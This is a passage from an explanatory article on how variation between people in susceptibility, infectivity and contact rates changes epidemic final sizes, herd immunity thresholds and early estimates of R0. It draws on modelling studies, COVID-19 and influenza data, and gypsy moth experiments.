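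Suppose that before the disease reached the two-group city, the authorities gave a perfect vaccine to a random 8.6% of people, the same share whose infection would bring Re down to 1. Re would start at 1.83, and the outbreak would infect 12% of the city instead of 15%. Random vaccination would have to cover 50% of the city to bring Re down to 1. If the authorities could identify the highly susceptible people and vaccinate only them, 6.3% of the city would be enough.

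*Coloured Epidemic Models* (Dutta, Izyumtseva and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar pattern when people differ in their contact rates. An outbreak infects a larger proportion of the groups with the highest contact rates, so the resulting immunity is concentrated in those groups.

Assuming equal susceptibility can also mislead analysts who work back from an outbreak's final size to R0, and then to the vaccination coverage that would have prevented it. Britton (1998), in *On Critical Vaccination Coverage in Multitype Epidemics*, proved that for any given final size, this assumption gives the lowest estimate of the coverage needed when people are vaccinated at random. In Britton's example, an outbreak infects 20% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size, or 40% overall. An analyst who assumed equal susceptibility would calculate a coverage of 22%, but the correct figure is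 30%. That is more than the 28% needed to prevent a larger outbreak, infecting 50%, in a uniform population.

The mistake would be far worse in the two-group city. An analyst who knew only that the outbreak had infected 15% would calculate an R0 of 1.08 and a required coverage of about 8%, when the city needs 50%.

Britton found that when vaccination starts with the most susceptible people, a varied population can need either more or less vaccine than a uniform one with the same final size, depending on the sizes of the groups and how much they differ.

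### Clusters of susceptible people

Highly susceptible people may mix mostly with one another, for example in a community where few parents vaccinate their children. Andersson and Britton give a final-size equation that allows any pattern of contact between groups. To find R0, they make a table of how many people in each group a case from each group would infect, and take its largest eigenvalue. If the groups rarely meet, R0 is close to the reproduction number of the group where the infection spreads fastest. The early growth rate then describes that group and contains almost no information about the others.

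Suppose people in the two-group city have 80% of their contacts within their own group and the rest at random, and R0 is again 2. The disease has to be less contagious than before for R0 to stay at 2, because clustering speeds up early growth. The equation gives an outbreak that infects 80% of the highly susceptible and about 0.1% of everyone else. In total, it infects 8% of the city, compared with 15% under random mixing, although both outbreaks grow at the same rate at first.

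Households are clusters on a smaller scale. Andersson and Britton assumed that one infected member infects the whole household, and asked how moving people between households changes the infection pressure on everyone else. They found no general answer, because whether such a change increased the pressure often depended on how much pressure the rest of the population had already generated.

A fast outbreak in one cluster can also hide a slower one elsewhere. Suppose a city of one million people has a district of 100,000 who have almost no contact with the rest. If the reproduction number in the district is 2 and the mean infectious period is 10 days, infections there double every 7 days. If the reproduction number in the rest of the city is 0.9, the infection cannot spread far outside the district, and the outbreak ends after infecting about 8% of the city. If it is 1.2, infections outside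 the district double only every 35 days, but the outbreak eventually infects 31% of the people there and 36% of the whole city. The citywide case counts would look almost the same in both situations for the first few weeks. A forecaster would need separate case counts from outside the district to tell them apart.

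## How does superspreading differ from variation in susceptibility?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Endo and colleagues measured superspreading by fitting a model to the numbers of imported and local cases in each affected country. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) reported their estimate that about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of transmission. A review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* (2023) found estimates ranging from 1% to 38% for the share of people who caused 80% of infections.

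In the two-group city, 10% of people account for 80% of total susceptibility, so an outbreak tends to infect the most susceptible people early. Superspreaders are also likely to be infected early if they infect many others because they meet more people, but not if they simply shed more virus. Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen (2023), in *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases*, describe the early depletion of superspreaders as a common belief that holds for some outbreaks, such as the 2022 mpox outbreak, but not for diseases in which biology makes some people more infectious.

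### When only infectivity varies

Suppose everyone in the city of one million has a susceptibility of 1, but infectivity is 8 for one person in ten and 0.222 for everyone else. R0 is again 2. At the start, a highly infectious case infects 16 people on average and any other case infects 0.44, so 10% of cases cause 80% of infections.

The highly infectious people are no easier to infect than anyone else, so throughout the outbreak they make up about 10% of both new cases and the people still uninfected. The average infectivity of new cases therefore stays at 1. The total infection pressure is R0 × Z, as in the homogeneous model, and everyone has the same chance of escaping it. The final-size equation is still Z = 1 − exp(−R0 Z), and the outbreak infects 80% of the city. *The Final Size of an Epidemic and Its Relation to the Basic Reproduction Number* (Andreasen, 2011) credits the general result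 to Junling Ma and David Earn (2006).

This result assumes random mixing. Kuylen, Torneri and colleagues (2022), in *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes*, simulated COVID-19 in a Belgian population with households, schools, workplaces and communities of about 500 people. With an R0 of about 3 and no added variation, outbreaks that took hold infected about 92.5% of people. Greater variation in infectiousness lowered this percentage somewhat, because a highly infectious person can infect only members of their own groups, and once most of those people are immune, the extra infectiousness has no effect. Variation in contact rates lowered the final size much more.

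### Extinction and erratic early counts

Variation in infectivity has a much bigger effect on whether an outbreak starts than variation in susceptibility does. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) found that superspreading makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive.

Modellers usually describe the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution, which has a mean of R0 and a dispersion parameter, d. A small d means that a few cases cause most infections. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks with probability generating functions*, explain how to find the probability q that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. It dies out only if every chain of infection from that first case does, and for the negative binomial this gives

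q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/d)^(−d)

With an R0 of 2, the probability q that an outbreak dies out is 50% when the dispersion parameter d is 1 and 89% when d is 0.1. Endo and colleagues estimated that d is about 0.1 for COVID-19. In the city where infectivity is either 8 or 0.222, q is 90%. In Kuylen and colleagues' simulations, the share of outbreaks that died out rose from 12.5% with no added variation to 72% with the most variation in infectiousness, but variation in contact rates made little difference.

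Early case counts are also erratic. In the example city, there is a 48% chance that none of the first seven cases is highly infectious. If none is, cases barely increase until a highly infectious person catches the disease and infects perhaps 16 others. A growth rate fitted to the early weeks depends heavily on when that happens.

Boudreau and colleagues tested how much small errors in the distribution of onward infections change the estimated chance of a large epidemic. The estimate is most sensitive near an R0 of 1 when d is above 0.3, and at higher values of R0 when d is 0.3 or below. A forecaster dealing with strong superspreading (low d) therefore can't assume the estimate is robust just because R0 is well above 1.

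### Why surviving outbreaks seem to grow faster

Outbreaks that die out after a few cases rarely attract attention, so forecasters mostly study the ones that survived. By chance, these tend to have spread faster than average at first, which makes the infection look more contagious than it is.

Ali, Overton and colleagues (2023) measured this bias in *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks*. They simulated outbreaks with a true R0 of 1.5, each starting with one case in a population of 100,000, and kept one million that became large. When they fitted the standard SIR equations to the first ten infectious periods of each outbreak, the estimates of R0 were too high on average.

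The error arises because the SIR equations describe the average of all outbreaks, including those that die out. With an R0 of 2 and a mean infectious period of 10 days, r is 0.1 per day. Thirty days after a single case arrives, the average number of infectious people is exp(3), or about 20. If everyone is equally infectious, half of all outbreaks die out, so the rest average about 40. An analyst who assumed steady growth from one case to 40 would calculate an r of 0.123 per day and an R0 of 2.2, and would forecast a final size of about 85% instead of 80%.

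Superspreading makes the bias worse. In the city where infectivity is 8 or 0.222, nine outbreaks in ten die out, so the large ones average about 200 infectious people on day 30. The same calculation gives an R0 of 2.8 and a forecast final size of 92%, but the true R0 is still 2 and the true final size is 80%.

Ali and colleagues corrected the bias with an equation for the average size of outbreaks that have not died out:

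growth rate of surviving outbreaks = β − γ + γ q₁

Here q₁ is the probability that a surviving outbreak has exactly one infectious person at that moment. It starts at 1 because each simulated outbreak begins with one case, and it falls towards zero as the outbreak grows. The extra term speeds up early growth because a lone case in a surviving outbreak can't recover before infecting someone. When Ali and colleagues fitted this equation instead, their estimates centred on the true value.

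The bias also disappears if analysts start the fit once there are enough cases to make extinction unlikely. With an R0 of 2 and equal infectivity, the chance of extinction falls to 3% once five people are infectious. In the city with highly variable infectivity, it doesn't fall below 5% until about 30 people are infectious. But starting later leaves less time before growth slows, which creates the opposite error.

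Wang and Valdano (2026), in *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks*, found the same upward bias in simulated outbreaks across Italian provinces. For each province, they estimated a reproduction number that allowed for travel between provinces. The estimates tended to be too high for small outbreaks and improved as outbreaks grew, but the number of infections needed for a good estimate depended on where the outbreak began. For Caserta, about 1,000 infections could be enough if the outbreak started in neighbouring Naples, but more than 100,000 were needed if it started in distant Genoa.

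Survivorship is only one reason early estimates run high. *Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak* (Mercer, Glass and Becker, 2011) adds that analysts sometimes mishandle imported cases and that outbreaks often begin in groups with unusually high transmission. Starting the fit later doesn't correct this last bias while the outbreak is still concentrated in those groups.

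### When contact activity varies

The simplest way to model differences in contact activity is proportionate mixing, in which people choose contacts at random from the whole population, and each person's chance of being chosen is proportional to how many contacts they make. Someone eight times as active as average is therefore eight times as likely as an average person to be chosen for any contact.

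Let a be a person's contact activity, scaled so that the population mean is 1. At the start, a case with activity a infects βa people per day, so over an average infectious period it infects (β/γ)a people. But early cases are not a random sample of the population. Each person's chance of being among them is proportional to a, which makes the average activity of new cases equal to the population average of a². Therefore

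R0 = (β/γ) × average of a² = (β/γ) × (1 + CV²)

In the two-group city, let one person in ten have an activity of 8 and the rest 0.222. The average of a² is 6.44, so an R0 of 2 requires a β/γ of only 0.31. If everyone had an activity of 1, the same infection would have an R0 of 0.31 and could not spread.

A person with activity a escapes a cumulative pressure A with probability exp(−aA), just as if a were susceptibility. The average number of people infected by each new case is now

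Re = (β/γ) × average of a² exp(−aA)

Activity appears squared because each active person who becomes immune is both one fewer easy target and one fewer potential superspreader. To find the final size, add up the pressure that all cases generate, each in proportion to its activity:

A = (β/γ) × average of a(1 − exp(−aA))

For the two-group city, A is 0.201. The outbreak infects 80% of the active group and 4% of everyone else, or about 12% of the city. Re reaches 1 when 6.8% of the city has caught the infection.

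The table compares the three kinds of variation, with an R0 of 2 in every row. The last column gives the chance that one infected person, chosen at random from the city, starts a large outbreak.

| What differs between people | Final size in the 10% group | Final size among everyone else | Final size in the whole city | Chance of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
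| Infectivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Susceptibility | 91% | 6% | 15% | 50% |
| Contact activity | 80% | 4% | 12% | 7% |

When activity varies, the active group behaves almost like a separate homogeneous population with an R0 of 2, because each active case infects about two other active people and the rest of the city hardly transmits. When only susceptibility varies, cases in the rest of the city are as infectious as those in the more susceptible group, so they add to the risk of infection in both groups.

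If activity follows a gamma distribution, averaging a² exp(−aA) gives (1 + CV²)(1 + A/k)^(−k−2). The uninfected fraction s is (1 + A/k)^(−k), as before, and 1/k is CV². Combining these gives

contact activity varies: Re = R0 × s^(1 + 2CV²)

susceptibility alone varies: Re = R0 × s^(1 + CV²)

With a CV of 2, the exponent is 9 if activity varies and 5 if only susceptibility does, so by the time 10% of people have been infected, Re has fallen by 61% or 41% respectively. With an R0 of 2, the herd immunity threshold is 7% and the final size is 14% if activity varies, compared with 13% and 23% if only susceptibility does. With the same R0 and a CV of 1, the final sizes are 38% and 50%. These results assume that active people stay active throughout the outbreak.

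Andreasen proved that under proportionate mixing, variation in contact activity never makes an outbreak larger than in a uniform population with the same R0. The proof also covers populations in which susceptibility and infectivity are not proportional, as long as more susceptible groups are also more infectious. Andreasen could not extend it to other mixing patterns, such as when people prefer contacts within their own group.

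### When susceptibility and infectivity are correlated

Contact activity is an extreme case in which susceptibility and infectivity rise together exactly. Real traits may be only loosely related, or may even move in opposite directions. El Khalifi (2026), in *Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models*, gives a final-size equation for any combination. With x for susceptibility and c for infectivity, both with a mean of 1, R0 is β/γ times the average of cx, as in Gupta and Landry's model. The total pressure by the end of the outbreak is

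A = (β/γ) × average of c(1 − exp(−xA))

and the final size is 1 minus the average of exp(−xA). Setting c equal to x gives the contact-activity formulas. If c and x are independent, c averages out and the final size is the same as when susceptibility alone varies.

Published models give conflicting results on how correlation between transmissibility and susceptibility affects outbreaks. Tuschhoff and Kennedy (2025), in *Heterogeneity in and correlation between host transmissibility and susceptibility can greatly impact epidemic dynamics*, searched the literature and found 11 models in nine papers. When the correlation was positive, most, but not all, of the models produced smaller outbreaks than would occur in a homogeneous population. Results for negative correlation conflicted. Almost none of the models compared correlated traits with equally variable but uncorrelated ones.

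Tuschhoff and Kennedy then ran their own simulations of 1,000 people. They drew each person's susceptibility and infectivity from gamma distributions with CVs between 0 and 3, set the correlation between the traits anywhere from −1 to 1, and ran 500 outbreaks for each combination. Positive correlation made large outbreaks more likely, faster and bigger than they were with uncorrelated traits, while negative correlation made them less likely and smaller. When their reproduction number was low, positive correlation could produce larger outbreaks than a homogeneous population had. At a reproduction number of 0.8, up to 26.2% of runs produced a large outbreak, though a homogeneous population should have none.

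These results are consistent with Andreasen's proof because Tuschhoff and Kennedy defined the reproduction number differently. They used the average number of people that a randomly chosen person would infect, β/γ, and held it fixed while changing the correlation. With a CV of 3 and perfectly matched traits, the average of cx is 10, so a value of 0.8 on their definition corresponds to an R0 of 8. In a large population, the outbreak would infect about 20% of people, whereas there would be no large outbreak if the traits were uncorrelated. But a forecaster who measured the early growth and applied the homogeneous model would predict that almost everyone would be infected.

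El Khalifi proved a more general version of the simulation result. If β/γ and the distribution of each trait stay the same, a stronger positive association between the traits never makes the outbreak smaller or less likely. Suppose β/γ is 1.5 and both traits follow gamma distributions with a CV of 1. The outbreak infects 33% of people if the traits are independent and 54% if they match perfectly, but matching them doubles R0 from 1.5 to 3. If only susceptibility varied and R0 were 3, the outbreak would infect 67%. So correlation makes the outbreak larger for a given β/γ but smaller for a given R0. Forecasters need the second comparison because they observe early growth, not β/γ.

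The same distinction probably explains why the greatest variation in contact rates raised the herd immunity threshold from about 57% to 64% in Kuylen and colleagues' simulations, although the contact-activity formula predicts a fall. The simulations kept the average contact rate fixed, so greater variation also made the infection spread faster at first.

A negative correlation between susceptibility and infectivity has the opposite effect. Tuschhoff and Kennedy suggest several ways it could arise. For example, people with weak immune systems may catch an infection easily but become so ill that they stay at home, and health workers may be heavily exposed but isolate at the first symptom. Suppose the highly susceptible people in the two-group city have an infectivity of 0.5 and everyone else has 1.06. If R0 is still 2, the outbreak infects 19% of the city, compared with 15% when everyone is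 equally infectious. The early cases are less infectious than average, so the same early growth implies a higher β/γ, and people infected later pass on more infections than the early cases did.

In extreme cases, an outbreak can be larger than the homogeneous forecast. Andreasen considered a population with an R0 of 2 in which half the people are extremely susceptible but cannot infect anyone. The other half sustain the outbreak among themselves, and 80% of them catch the infection. Everyone in the extremely susceptible half also catches it, which brings the total to 90%, or 1.127 times the homogeneous forecast. A population this extreme seems unlikely, and Andreasen notes that the biological importance of such negative correlations between susceptibility and infectiousness is still unclear.

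### Places where infection spreads easily

Superspreading can also depend on places, such as nightclubs or meat-packing plants. Wallace, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Hotspot model shows how location-based superspreading accelerates and reshapes epidemics*, simulated 1,000 people who each had a fixed daily probability of visiting a high-risk location. Infected visitors could infect other visitors there at a high rate, and every infected person could infect anyone in the community at a low rate. Wallace and colleagues varied how widely the visiting probabilities differed and how much transmission took place at the hotspot.

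Hotspots made large outbreaks less likely than in a homogeneous population. When outbreaks did occur, they infected many more people than in the homogeneous model if the reproduction number was below about 1.5. From 1.5 to somewhere between 2 and 3, they had a higher peak but infected fewer people in total. Above that range, both the peak and the total were lower.

Re rose at first in these simulations, whereas in the homogeneous model it only falls. Frequent visitors were the most likely to catch the infection and kept visiting once infected, so the average case became more infectious during the first few rounds of transmission. Re then dropped sharply as the frequent visitors recovered and became immune.

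The larger outbreaks at low reproduction numbers depend on this early rise. Wallace and colleagues calculated R0 from the average visiting probability, so it describes a randomly chosen first case and leaves out the extra transmission among frequent visitors. They matched populations on this R0 rather than on observed growth. By the time a health authority had enough cases to estimate r, frequent visitors would already be overrepresented among those cases, so the estimate would include much of the rise.

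## Can early case data reveal how much people differ?

Variation in susceptibility slows the growth in cases from the first infections, but the effect is tiny at the stage when a forecast is most useful. The table compares two populations with an R0 of 2 and a mean infectious period of 10 days. Everyone in one population is equally susceptible, while susceptibility in the other follows a gamma distribution with a k of 0.25. The doubling times are for the number of infectious people.

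| Share of people infected so far | Re, no variation | Re, k = 0.25 | Doubling time, no variation | Doubling time, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.9 days | 6.9 days |
| 1% | 1.98 | 1.90 | 7.1 days | 7.7 days |
| 5% | 1.90 | 1.55 | 7.7 days | 12.7 days |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.18 | 8.7 days | 38 days |

When 1% of people have been infected, Re differs by 4% between the varied and uniform populations. A week of growth at these rates would leave the varied population with about 5% fewer infectious people. A small increase in testing could hide that gap, and a 4% drop in contacts could produce it in a population with no variation. In a small town, chance could also hide or produce the gap. If 100 of 10,000 people have been infected, about 50 of them caught the infection in the past week. A count of that size typically varies by about 14% through chance, and by more if a few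 cases cause most infections.

Once 10% of people have been infected, the outbreak in the varied population has almost stopped growing. Any health authority would notice the slowdown, but to work out from it how much people differ, the authority would also need to know that 10% had been infected, and case reports don't show that.

### Unreported infections

*Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* gives a simple approximation for the early decline in Re:

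Re ≈ R0 × (1 − λ × fraction infected)

The paper calls λ the immunity factor. If people differ only in susceptibility, λ is 1 + CV², which is 1 with no variation and 5 at k = 0.25. Forecasters see reported cases, not infections. If a fraction f of infections is reported, the formula becomes

Re ≈ R0 × (1 − (λ/f) × reported cases as a share of the population)

Early case counts can therefore reveal only the ratio λ/f. Suppose a city of one million people has 10,000 reported cases and Re has fallen from 2 to 1.90. This could happen if doctors have reported every infection, so 1% of people have been infected, and k is 0.25. The same data could arise if doctors have reported one infection in five, so 5% of people have been infected, and everyone is equally susceptible. The outbreak would infect about 230,000 people in the first scenario and 800,000 in the second. The larger outbreak would produce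 fewer reports, about 160,000 compared with 230,000.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would reveal its true value. During purely exponential growth, k is not identifiable, however accurate the case counts are, because every value of k produces the same curve. Once growth slows, k becomes identifiable in theory, but only if the analyst knows what fraction of infections is reported and how contact rates have changed. An antibody survey can supply the reported fraction, but changes in contact rates are harder to measure.

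### Early growth in simulated outbreaks

Simulations remove the reporting problem, because the analyst sees every infection. Even so, Lunelli and Pugliese found no general rule for predicting final size from r in their multigroup populations, and their set-up helps to explain why. They drew the groups' internal transmission rates from lognormal distributions, and transmission between groups made up either 3% or 31% of the average total. They chose averages that would give a uniform population an R0 of 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, close to the values for influenza. For each set of rates, they collected ten outbreaks that infected at least 10% of people.

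Outbreaks grew faster when the groups mixed more, but an analyst could not tell from r alone how much the groups mixed or how much they differed. When Lunelli and Pugliese instead put every group's actual rate into the equations, the predicted final sizes closely matched those of the simulated outbreaks.

Knowing the true R0 would not have helped much either. R0 depends mostly on the group with the fastest transmission, and it reached about 35 in one case. Observed growth implied far lower values, because an outbreak confined to one fast group soon runs out of people to infect. The groups differed in transmission, which affects both catching and passing on the infection, so the results apply more directly to contact activity than to susceptibility alone.

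In *Effects of distribution of infection rate on epidemic models*, Lachiany and Louzoun (2016) observed selective depletion in simulated outbreaks. They concluded that forecasters need to know, in addition to r, how fast the average susceptibility of infected and uninfected people is changing. Nobody can observe these averages directly, so they suggested dividing new infections by the number of people currently infected and tracking how quickly that ratio falls.

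In the notation of the earlier sections, the ratio is β × m × s. It falls faster when the mean susceptibility of the uninfected, m, is falling, but it also falls when people reduce their contacts and β drops. In Sierra Leone's Ebola epidemic, the ratio declined rapidly from an early stage. Lachiany and Louzoun attributed this to the early removal of high-risk people, but isolating patients would have had the same effect. Their models with varied susceptibility also fitted the epidemics in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone better than a model without that variation. However, the models held transmission constant and treated population size as an unknown, so the better fit is weak evidence that susceptibility caused the slowdown.

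### One German wave, three explanations

Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues (2020), in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, ran into the same difficulty with Germany's first COVID-19 wave. They fitted the gamma model to reported infections that later proved fatal, which should depend less on changes in testing than total reported cases do. With transmission held constant, as if restrictions had no effect, the model matched the wave well for any k below about 0.2. The homogeneous model could not match it unless transmission fell.

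They then let transmission change over time and found that the model could reproduce almost any curve. Three different histories, all starting with an R0 of 2, fitted the data up to July 2020. The last column of the table shows what Re would have been, according to the gamma formula, if contacts had returned to normal on 1 July.

| Susceptibility | Fall in transmission | Progress to the herd immunity threshold by 1 July | Share of people infected | Re with normal contacts |
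|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | Strong and sustained | 6–7% | About 3% | 1.9 |
| k = 0.1 | Moderate and sustained | About 45% | About 3% | 1.5 |
| k = 0.1, outbreak starts three days earlier | Mild, then relaxed | About 95% | About 6% | 1.0 |

A government that believed the bottom row would have concluded that it could safely lift all restrictions, but if it believed the top row, it would have expected a new wave almost as fast as the first. Even a perfect antibody survey could not have distinguished between the top two rows, because about 3% of people have been infected in both. Movement data didn't settle the matter either. Movement fell sharply and recovered slowly, roughly in line with the fitted changes in transmission.

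The infection fatality rate provides a partial check. When Neipel and colleagues held transmission constant and set k to 0.05, the fit implied that 0.13% of infections were fatal. If the true rate was 0.65%, the same deaths came from one-fifth as many infections, and k would have to be about 0.01. That is a CV of 10, far more variation than in any example so far. A higher fatality rate therefore makes it less plausible that variation alone ended the wave.

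### Seven influenza seasons in Italy

This is less of a problem for seasonal influenza, because most seasons have no lockdowns. Tekeli and colleagues fitted two models to estimated weekly infections in Italy from 2014–15 to 2023–24, excluding the three seasons disrupted by pandemic restrictions. In both models, the transmission rate and the number of people infected in the first week were unknown. The third unknown was k in the gamma model and the share of people already immune in the homogeneous model.

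Both models fitted very well. R², the share of the variation in weekly infections that a model accounts for, was between 0.944 and 0.993 for the homogeneous model and between 0.956 and 0.995 for the gamma model. The gamma model did better in six of the seven seasons, but never by more than about 0.011. Tekeli and colleagues did not run a formal statistical comparison. The improvement in fit alone does not justify including k, although k replaced another parameter and so made the model no more complicated.

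The immune share and the variance in susceptibility seem to account for the same variation between seasons. Ranking the seasons by estimated immune share, which ranges from 46% to 87%, gives the same order as ranking them by estimated variance in susceptibility. This makes sense because a population with an immune group already varies in susceptibility. In effect, Tekeli and colleagues compared two shapes of distribution and could not clearly distinguish them using seven complete epidemic curves.

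Tekeli and colleagues instead base their argument for the gamma model on blood tests, which suggest that far fewer Italians are immune at the start of a season than the homogeneous fits require. That is a good reason to doubt the homogeneous fits, but the gamma model also makes an unrealistic assumption, that nobody is completely immune. Its estimates of k also depend on how well the researchers corrected for unreported infections. They used data from whole seasons and caution that predicting a season in progress is a very different task.

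### Data on people who escaped infection

Case counts include only people who caught the infection. Records of people who were exposed but not infected contain more information about susceptibility. Müller, Lorke and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulent Epidemics*, credit several groups, including Tuschhoff and Kennedy, with pointing out that contact tracing and household studies could provide these records.

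Contact tracers can compare how often people are infected at their first and second exposures. If susceptibility varies, people who escape infection the first time are, on average, less susceptible than those who don't, so a second exposure should infect a smaller share of them. Suppose a certain kind of exposure infects 20% of people the first time. If everyone is equally susceptible, it will also infect 20% of those who escaped and are exposed again. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter k, it will infect 17% of them when k is 1 and 11% when k is 0.25. If the first rate is already well measured, about 140 second exposures would give an 80% chance of distinguishing 11% from 20%, while distinguishing 17% from 20% would take about 1,100.

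This comparison doesn't require the outbreak to have slowed, so it could work in the first weeks if tracers found enough people exposed twice. But the two exposures must be equally risky. If second exposures tend to be shorter, people will seem to differ more than they do. Undetected infections cause a similar error, because tracers will record an infected person as having escaped and then mistake that person's immunity for low susceptibility.

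Household studies can measure how much people differ using only the number infected in each home, if researchers test everyone. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* simulated homes of five people in which a case had an average 20% chance of infecting each contact. With no variation between people, the infection reached all five in 33% of homes. When the most infectious 20% of people caused 80% of infections, that share fell only to 27%. When the most susceptible 20% accounted for 80% of total susceptibility, it fell to 5%, and outbreaks that stopped at three people became about twice as common. The pattern of outbreak sizes can therefore distinguish variation in susceptibility from superspreading.

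The estimates are imprecise, however. In simulated studies of 5,000 people, the method could usually estimate the 20% chance of infection to within about 5 percentage points. But when 20% of people caused 80% of infections, its estimates of that 20% ranged from 2% to 38%. Its estimates of variation in susceptibility were also much less certain than those of the average risk. Applied to real COVID-19 household studies, the method found strong evidence that people differ greatly in both infectiousness and susceptibility.

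The household method assumes that one person brings the infection into each home and that susceptibility and infectivity are unrelated. Müller and colleagues add that such studies generally have to assume that household members don't resemble one another in susceptibility, although relatives share genes and often past infections. Household studies also provide little information about contact activity outside the home, which could matter just as much for the final size.

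### Survival analysis

Survival analysis uses both whether each person caught the infection and how long they stayed uninfected. In *Estimating transmission parameters from stochastic epidemic models using survival analysis techniques*, Putter, Lu and Wallinga (2026) simulated outbreaks among 1,000 people and recorded how many others were infectious while each person remained at risk. When everyone was equally susceptible, dividing the number of infections by total exposure gave a transmission rate of 1.99, close to the true value of 2.

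They then gave people gamma-distributed susceptibility with a variance of 1 and left the mean transmission rate at 2. The same calculation now gave an estimated rate of 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.16. The interval is narrow but excludes the true value because it reflects only chance error, not the error from ignoring differences in susceptibility. When they allowed the estimated rate to vary over time, it appeared to change during the outbreak, although the true rate was constant.

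A real change in behaviour can produce the same pattern, but Putter and colleagues note that the effect of an intervention can be identified if people experience it at different times. For example, if one region closes its schools two weeks before another, analysts can compare the two. If every region closes them on the same day, analysts can't separate the effect of the closures from everything else that changes over time, including selective depletion.

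Putter and colleagues describe frailty models as a promising way to estimate variation in susceptibility, but they have not yet produced an estimate. *Marginal Likelihood Inference for Fitting Dynamical Survival Analysis Models* (2026) includes gamma frailty, using the same power of s as the gamma model, in a method that works with ordinary case counts. This removes the need for individual records but brings back the original problem that a gradual fall in β can slow the curve much as variation in susceptibility does.

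Real data are also much less complete than simulated data. The approach requires the numbers of susceptible and infectious people throughout the outbreak, which analysts usually have to estimate. Putter and colleagues tried it on daily cases from a 2009 swine flu outbreak at Washington State University, assuming a population of 18,234. With a constant transmission rate, the fit gave an R0 just below 1 and predicted a decline from the first day, but cases peaked after about ten days. A changing rate fitted much better, but they could not tell whether transmission had really changed or another assumption, such as the population size, was wrong.

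### Fluctuations between regions

To look for signs of variation, Müller and colleagues studied how unevenly COVID-19 spread across Germany in the winter wave of 2020–21. They used county-level case data and merged neighbouring counties into areas of different sizes. Infections were more unevenly distributed among small areas than among large ones, and this trend showed no sign of levelling off even at the size of a single county. They also measured whether areas with many past infections still had many current ones.

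They then simulated about 4.2 million people, arranged in social units from families up to large regions, to see what kinds of variation would reproduce the pattern. Clustered contacts alone did not reproduce it. When clustering was strong, the infection used up the susceptible people in the early hot spots and moved elsewhere, so late in the wave the areas with many past infections had few current ones, whereas in Germany badly affected areas tended to stay badly affected. The simulations came closer to the German pattern when susceptibility differed between social units of every size. Müller and colleagues concluded that a combination of varied susceptibility, varied contact rates and clustering explained the data best.

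With an Re of 1.4 at the start of the wave, the epidemic infected 20% to 35% of people in the best-matching simulations, compared with about half in a homogeneous population. The real wave infected about 9%, assuming one infection in three was reported. In these models, variation between people therefore accounts for part of the gap between the homogeneous forecast and the outcome, and restrictions and caution could explain much of the rest.

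The method needs case counts for many small areas, and it works late in a wave. The main comparison used data from 18 December, when the wave had reached two-thirds of its final size. Müller and colleagues judged the match qualitatively and gave no margins of error for the amount of variation. Differences in local testing could distort the pattern, and the apparent variation in susceptibility could partly reflect local differences in restrictions or behaviour.

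The method also can't detect differences between individuals that average out within each area. When Müller and colleagues added more of this variation to their simulations, the regional pattern barely changed, but the share of people infected fell from about 35% to 19%. Measuring such differences directly would require exposing people repeatedly to a known infection pressure without their becoming immune in between. Müller and colleagues note that this is feasible for some diseases, such as malaria, but not in general. Such measurements are easier in animals because researchers can control the dose.

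## Do experiments show that measured susceptibility predicts outbreak size?

Biologists have measured how much susceptibility varies in gypsy moths, rainbow trout and house finches. Such measurements make it possible to check whether outbreaks turn out as the variation implies. Variation in susceptibility helped explain real epidemics among the moths, but an experiment with live outbreaks in finches did not find the predicted effect.

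### How a dose-response experiment works

In a dose-response experiment, researchers give groups of animals different doses of a pathogen and count how many in each group become infected. If all the animals are equally susceptible, the share infected at dose d is

1 − exp(−pd)

where p measures how easily one unit of the pathogen infects an animal. This is the escape formula from the two-group city, with a dose set by the researcher in place of the cumulative infection pressure. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution and p is its mean, the share infected is

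1 − (1 + pd/k)^(−k)

The dose-response curve is flatter when susceptibility varies. Suppose a certain dose infects half the animals. If the animals are identical, a dose ten times larger infects 99.9% of them and a dose ten times smaller infects 7%. If their susceptibility varies with k = 0.25, the figures are 71% and 20%, because a few animals are infected by very small doses and others resist very large ones. Researchers estimate k from how much the curve flattens.

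This works only if every animal in a group receives the same dose. Uneven doses also flatten the curve, so they can make the animals' susceptibility seem more varied than it is.

### Gypsy moths

Gypsy moth caterpillars die of a virus they swallow with contaminated leaves, and their bodies then release more virus onto the foliage. Dwyer, Elkinton and Buonaccorsi, who derived the power law from gamma-distributed susceptibility in 1997, also measured this variation in the field. They put groups of 25 caterpillars on oak branches carrying different densities of virus, enclosed the branches in bags, and found out how many had caught the virus after a week.

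*Pathogen-Driven Outbreaks in Forest Defoliators Revisited* (Dwyer, Dushoff and colleagues, 2000) lists CVs over three years of 0.90, 1.60 and 1.44 for wild caterpillars, and 0.81, 1.00 and 0.77 for a strain that had spent 140 generations in a laboratory.

These figures include differences in feeding as well as in resistance to the virus. Laboratory tests usually discard caterpillars that don't finish their dose, so they measure only the risk of infection after a known exposure. In *Host-Pathogen Interactions, Insect Outbreaks, and Natural Selection for Disease Resistance*, Elderd, Dushoff and Dwyer (2008) prefer the branch method because an epidemic model needs the overall risk of infection.

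Elderd and colleagues report that the model with variation in susceptibility described virus epidemics much better than the homogeneous model did. Dwyer and colleagues add that the model with variation could predict the timing and severity of epidemics within a single season.

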